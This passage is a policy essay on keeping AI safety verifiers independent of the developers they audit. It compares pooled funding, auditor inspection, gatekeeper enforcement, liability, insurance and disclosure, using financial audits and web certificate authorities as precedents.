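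The main benefit is that a verifier would no longer fear losing a client, which is an especially strong fear when it has only a few. It could still gain by skipping tests or taking a bribe, so someone would still have to check its work.

The levy would cost developers little. If five developers, each with annual revenue of $20 billion, paid 0.02% of it, the fund would collect $20 million a year. Five AAL-2 audits at $1.5 million each would cost $7.5 million, leaving $12.5 million for repeat tests, accident investigations and training new verifiers. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto.

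The best evidence for assigning verifiers is the experiment in Gujarat, which combined assignment with pooled payment and back-checks. The precedents Kalkar and colleagues cite are weaker. American public companies pay compulsory fees to the body that oversees auditors, but each company still hires its own auditor. Drug companies' fees pay for the government's own reviewers. The closest match is Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can appoint a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense, but only case by case. Governments therefore have much more experience collecting such fees than assigning private auditors to a whole industry. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on any alternative to the auditee-pays model and recommended more research rather than a particular replacement.

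The best objection is that every verifier would depend on the same customer. An administrator that disliked delays and lawsuits might favour verifiers whose audits caused neither, and a developer that captured the administrator would influence every audit. Awarding contracts could also be slow. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a committee that took three months would always be late. Assigning a verifier to a developer for three years, with dismissal only for misconduct or poor work, would reduce both problems.

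Assignment also requires enough verifiers to choose from. If only two firms can audit a frontier developer and one has a conflict of interest, the administrator has to assign the other. The law would have to guarantee access as well as payment, because METR's experience at OpenAI shows that a verifier can feel pressure over access even when it takes no fee.

### Who inspects the auditors?

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. According to the PCAOB, its more than 500 inspectors examine 220 to 230 firms a year. They select audits mainly by risk and check whether the auditor had enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the company's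 accounts may still have been right.

The newest results for the six largest firms came out in August 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
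| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, because inspectors look for risky ones. The rates still show how much poor work can continue under regular inspection. BDO and Grant Thornton also sell audits against AIUC-1. Different staff may do that work, and it may be much better, but nobody publishes comparable figures for it.

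The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that a drop this large had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of occurring randomly, and that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14% to 17%. Firms can challenge draft findings privately, and the post suggests that the PCAOB's board may have removed some of them, though it describes this as speculation.

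The suspicion exists because the PCAOB is under political pressure. The House of Representatives voted to abolish it in 2025, but the Senate removed the provision from the bill. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the PCAOB, then replaced all but one of its board members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the budget "a crucial check" on the board's authority over audit firms, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). The PCAOB's new chairman is a retired EY auditor, although there is no evidence that he influenced EY's results.

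Enforcement has also slowed. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the PCAOB completed 28 cases against auditors in 2025 before its previous chair left in July, and five afterwards. In August 2026 it planned to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also dropped a rule, due to take effect this month, that would have made the largest firms appoint an outsider to review their quality controls.

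Some evidence suggests that the PCAOB is not lenient with auditors. In June it reported that 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected were faulty. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the board created five enforcement units in November, including one for "super intelligence". But a falling deficiency rate can mean either better audits or gentler inspectors, and readers can't tell which from the published reports. It would help if the board published each draft finding it removed, along with the reason for removing it.

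Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. It would be a non-profit that could pay competitive salaries, with standards approved by government and the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To make capture harder, it would have several sources of funding, and several governments would appoint its board, with many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. These safeguards address the PCAOB's weakness, which is that one agency controls both its budget and its board. But governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on appointments.

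The small number of frontier developers makes inspection easier. If repeat audits catch half of lenient passes, they must cover half of all audits to keep a verifier with four equal clients honest. For four developers audited once a year, that means two repeat audits, or $3 million a year if each AAL-2 audit costs $1.5 million. The security risk is a bigger drawback than the expense, because a second team would need the same access to the developer's secrets. A deficiency rate would also mean little with so few audits, since one bad audit in four would make it 25%, so the overseer would have to publish its reasoning about each audit.

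### What happens when a browser stops trusting a certifier?

When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate showing that the site controls the bank's web address. Websites choose and pay the firms that issue these certificates, called certificate authorities, although some certificates are free. The authorities also choose and pay their own auditors, so the party being checked pays its checker at both levels.

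Most of the discipline on certificate authorities comes from browser makers such as Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. They agree on minimum rules with the authorities and decide which ones their browsers will trust. If a browser stops trusting an authority, visitors to its clients' websites see a warning page, and the clients quickly buy certificates elsewhere.

In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that had passed its audits, and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one of them to spy on Iranian users of Gmail. DigiNotar had discovered the intrusion in July but told neither the browser makers nor the public. When the false certificate came to light at the end of August, the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

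An Iranian user had exposed the attack after seeing a warning in Google's Chrome browser. To depend less on luck, Google developed public logs of certificates, and since 2018 Chrome has required new certificates to appear in them. Any company can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. In 2015 Google found that staff at Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued unrequested certificates for Google's web addresses as tests.

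In 2017, outsiders found more improper Symantec certificates in the logs. Google then accused Symantec of failing to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec said that only 127 were improper and called Google's claims exaggerated. Google withdrew trust anyway, and Symantec sold its certificate business. The withdrawal took until October 2018, because dropping such a large authority at once would have broken many websites. An AI gatekeeper would face the same problem if most of its customers relied on one developer or one verifier.

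Browser makers can also punish auditors. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, had backdated certificates to evade a rule. It stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign. Few buyers of SOC 2 reports could do anything similar.

A public log would help in AI, although it couldn't catch false certificates as reliably as one for websites does. Google knew that it hadn't requested Symantec's test certificates, whereas nobody has equally clear proof that an agent is unsafe. But if each entry gave the agent's version, limits, verifier and test results, the retailer could see at once that Larkfield's certificate covered refunds of only £50. Anyone could also have noticed that hundreds of Delve's clients reported identical results.

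Cloud providers come closest to having a browser's power over AI agents. A cloud marketplace could refuse to list Larkfield's agent unless it had a current certificate from an approved verifier, and software could check this whenever the agent changed. But cloud providers would be poor gatekeepers for frontier developers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so cutting off a leading model would hurt their investments as well as their sales. Google also has a conflict of interest in web certificates, since it runs its own certificate authority, but it lost far less by dropping Symantec than it would by dropping a major AI model.

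Large buyers have fewer such conflicts, but even most of them are too small to change a developer's behaviour on their own. Banks or retailers could jointly adopt a list of acceptable verifiers and remove any that failed a back-check. They would need legal advice, because competition law restricts agreements among competitors to boycott a supplier.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits at a stated assurance level for the AI they buy, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence. This needs no new regulator, but it doesn't affect developers that sell nothing to governments. A defence ministry that depends on one model may also be reluctant to give it up.

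Shipping shows how powerful a gatekeeper can be. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability insurance. When the United States and its European allies cut off that insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012, Iran's exports plummeted. The ports only had to require a document, and that was enough because a tanker has few other places to unload. An AI developer, however, can usually find another cloud provider or customer.

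### Which lawsuits should a verifier fear?

A developer might sue a verifier because a harsh report lowered its share price, while an injured person might sue because a lenient report left a danger in place. Protecting verifiers from developers' lawsuits makes it safer to write an honest report, but extending that protection to lawsuits by injured people also makes it safer to write a careless one.

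Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors, who have much less money than developers, will refuse to examine the riskiest systems if doing so could make them liable for huge losses. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as injured people still have someone to sue. The FRONTIER Act goes much further by protecting licensed verifiers even from most claims of deliberate misconduct.

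If lawmakers choose to limit damages instead, the limit should be several times the fee. Suppose a verifier charges $1 million and could save $300,000 by skipping tests, but would then face a 5% chance of having to pay the maximum damages. The expected legal cost of skipping the tests is only $50,000 if the limit equals the fee, but $500,000 if the limit is ten times the fee, which is more than the verifier saves.

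The law would also have to say who can sue. The retailer has no contract with Larkfield's auditor, and the card-industry cases show how easily a claim can fail without one. A statute could let buyers sue if the auditor knew they would receive the report.

The best objection to using lawsuits to hold auditors accountable is that they come too late and courts judge auditors with hindsight. An auditor who fears being sued may fill a report with disclaimers instead of testing more thoroughly. A simpler measure is to make the lead auditor sign the report personally. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that this improved financial audits, and it would at least give the lead auditor a reason to read the report before it is released.

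### Could insurers hire the testers?

AI Frontiers proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance instead of letting them hire their own certifiers. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a strong reason to choose a thorough tester. The insurance would also compensate some victims.

Insurers have sometimes judged rare dangers well. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident for every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the estimate in a government report was one in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years rather than every 200. The insurers were much closer to the actual rate, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). Trout works for AIUC but completed the underlying research before joining.

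Insurance can also make things worse. A developer with insurance has less to lose from an accident, and an insurer may find it cheaper to fight claims than to prevent harm. Trout reports that lawyers supplied by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risks. CSIS reports that American state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from company policies. Specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI can reportedly get only about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds.

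Correlated losses are part of the reason. Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, about ten companies will claim in a typical year, and the insurer will rarely pay more than $200 million. But suppose all the companies' agents run on the same model, and a flaw in it makes them all fail once in a hundred years. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in the year they fail.

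A payout limit keeps the insurer solvent but reduces its reason to pay for thorough testing. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, and its insurer would pay at most $300 million. An audit that halves the chance would save the insurer an average of $1.5 million a year and society $50 million. The insurer would pay $1 million for that audit but not $5 million, even though $5 million is a tenth of what the audit would save society.

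Several proposals are meant to increase the amount at stake. Trout favours a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Each developer would help pay for its rivals' disasters, so it would want them to be careful. With only a few members, however, the mutual might avoid strict rules they all disliked, and rivals would be reluctant to show it their secrets. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related idea, in which frontier developers would share legal responsibility for catastrophes that one of them caused.

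AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which would pay them regularly but could lose them their capital if a defined disaster occurred. CSIS proposes that the federal government prepare to cover losses too large for the private market, as it does for nuclear power. That would compensate more victims but give private insurers less reason to prevent the largest disasters.

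Any insurance requirement should bar developers from meeting it through an insurer they own. Otherwise, a developer could in effect insure itself and choose its own testers again. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends this ban, along with limiting the requirement to catastrophic risks.

CSIS thinks the most basic problem is that insurers can't see which models a company uses or whether its safeguards exist. It therefore wants governments to license independent verifiers who would provide that information. So insurance can't replace verification, but it can change who hires the verifier. If the developer still hires the verifier, the insurer will rely on the same doubtful certificate as everyone else.

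### Publishing failures as well as passes

Certificates mislead partly because buyers see so little of the audits behind them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state in every report what they examined, what they left out and why, how much assurance they offer, and any reservations they had. Auditors would also disclose any access the developer refused. Buyers could then notice that an audit was narrow before relying on it.

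Failed and abandoned audits should be public too. In the earlier example of auditor shopping, half of all agents are unsafe and an auditor misjudges one in five, so a buyer who sees one pass puts the chance that the agent is safe at 80%. If the buyer could see that two other auditors had failed the agent, the chance would drop to 20%. If all three had passed it, the chance would rise to more than 98%.

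An American public company that changes its auditor must normally announce this within four business days and report any recent disagreements with the old auditor. It must also publish what it pays the auditor for audits and for other services. An AI scheme could likewise require verifiers to report every engagement that ended without a certificate. Published fees would expose audits priced too low to be real, such as an AAL-2 audit for $60,000 when the work should cost at least $1 million.

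Companies may stay away from a voluntary scheme. Larkfield, for example, might skip certification if a failed first attempt would stay on its public record for years. The scheme could publish failures only after giving the company a fixed time to repair them, and note the repair in the same entry. Once audits become compulsory in Illinois in 2028, frontier developers there won't be able to avoid them, so a law could require those developers to publish more.

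Some facts would still have to stay secret, such as an unrepaired weakness in a model. Pass rates would help buyers compare firms that certify hundreds of agents but would be of little use in judging a verifier with three clients. Many buyers ignore the reports they already receive, so disclosure will work better if the entries follow a standard format that a marketplace, an insurer or a buyer's software can check automatically.

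### How the remedies compare

Scheme owners could require fuller reports immediately, and large buyers could refuse certificates from verifiers they distrust, but assigning verifiers to unwilling developers requires a law. For frontier developers, verification fees are small relative to revenue, so the harder problems are finding enough qualified verifiers and giving them independent authority.

| Remedy | Weakness it addresses | Cost | Legal change needed | Fit with a few very large clients |
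|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund and assigned verifiers | Clients choose and can drop their verifier | The audits plus modest administration | A law requiring payment and access | Strong, if several qualified verifiers exist |
| Inspections and repeat audits | Careless work goes unnoticed | A few million dollars a year for frontier developers | None for voluntary reviews; a law for penalties | Strong, because inspectors could examine every audit |
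| Enforcement by cloud providers, buyers or governments | A bad certificate has no consequences | Low for the gatekeeper, high for companies it excludes | None for private buyers; purchasing rules for governments | Weak, because few gatekeepers can do without a leading model |
| Verifier liability | Verifiers lose little when they are careless | Higher audit fees and insurance for verifiers | A law or new court decisions | Moderate, because verifiers can't pay for a catastrophe |
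| Compulsory insurance for developers | The party hiring the tester wants a pass | Potentially very large premiums | A law that bars developers from insuring themselves | Weak with ordinary insurers, better with a well-run mutual |
| Fuller disclosure | Buyers can't see narrow scope, failed attempts or suspiciously low fees | Low | None if the scheme owner requires it; a law for unwilling developers | Strong for scope and access, weak for pass rates |
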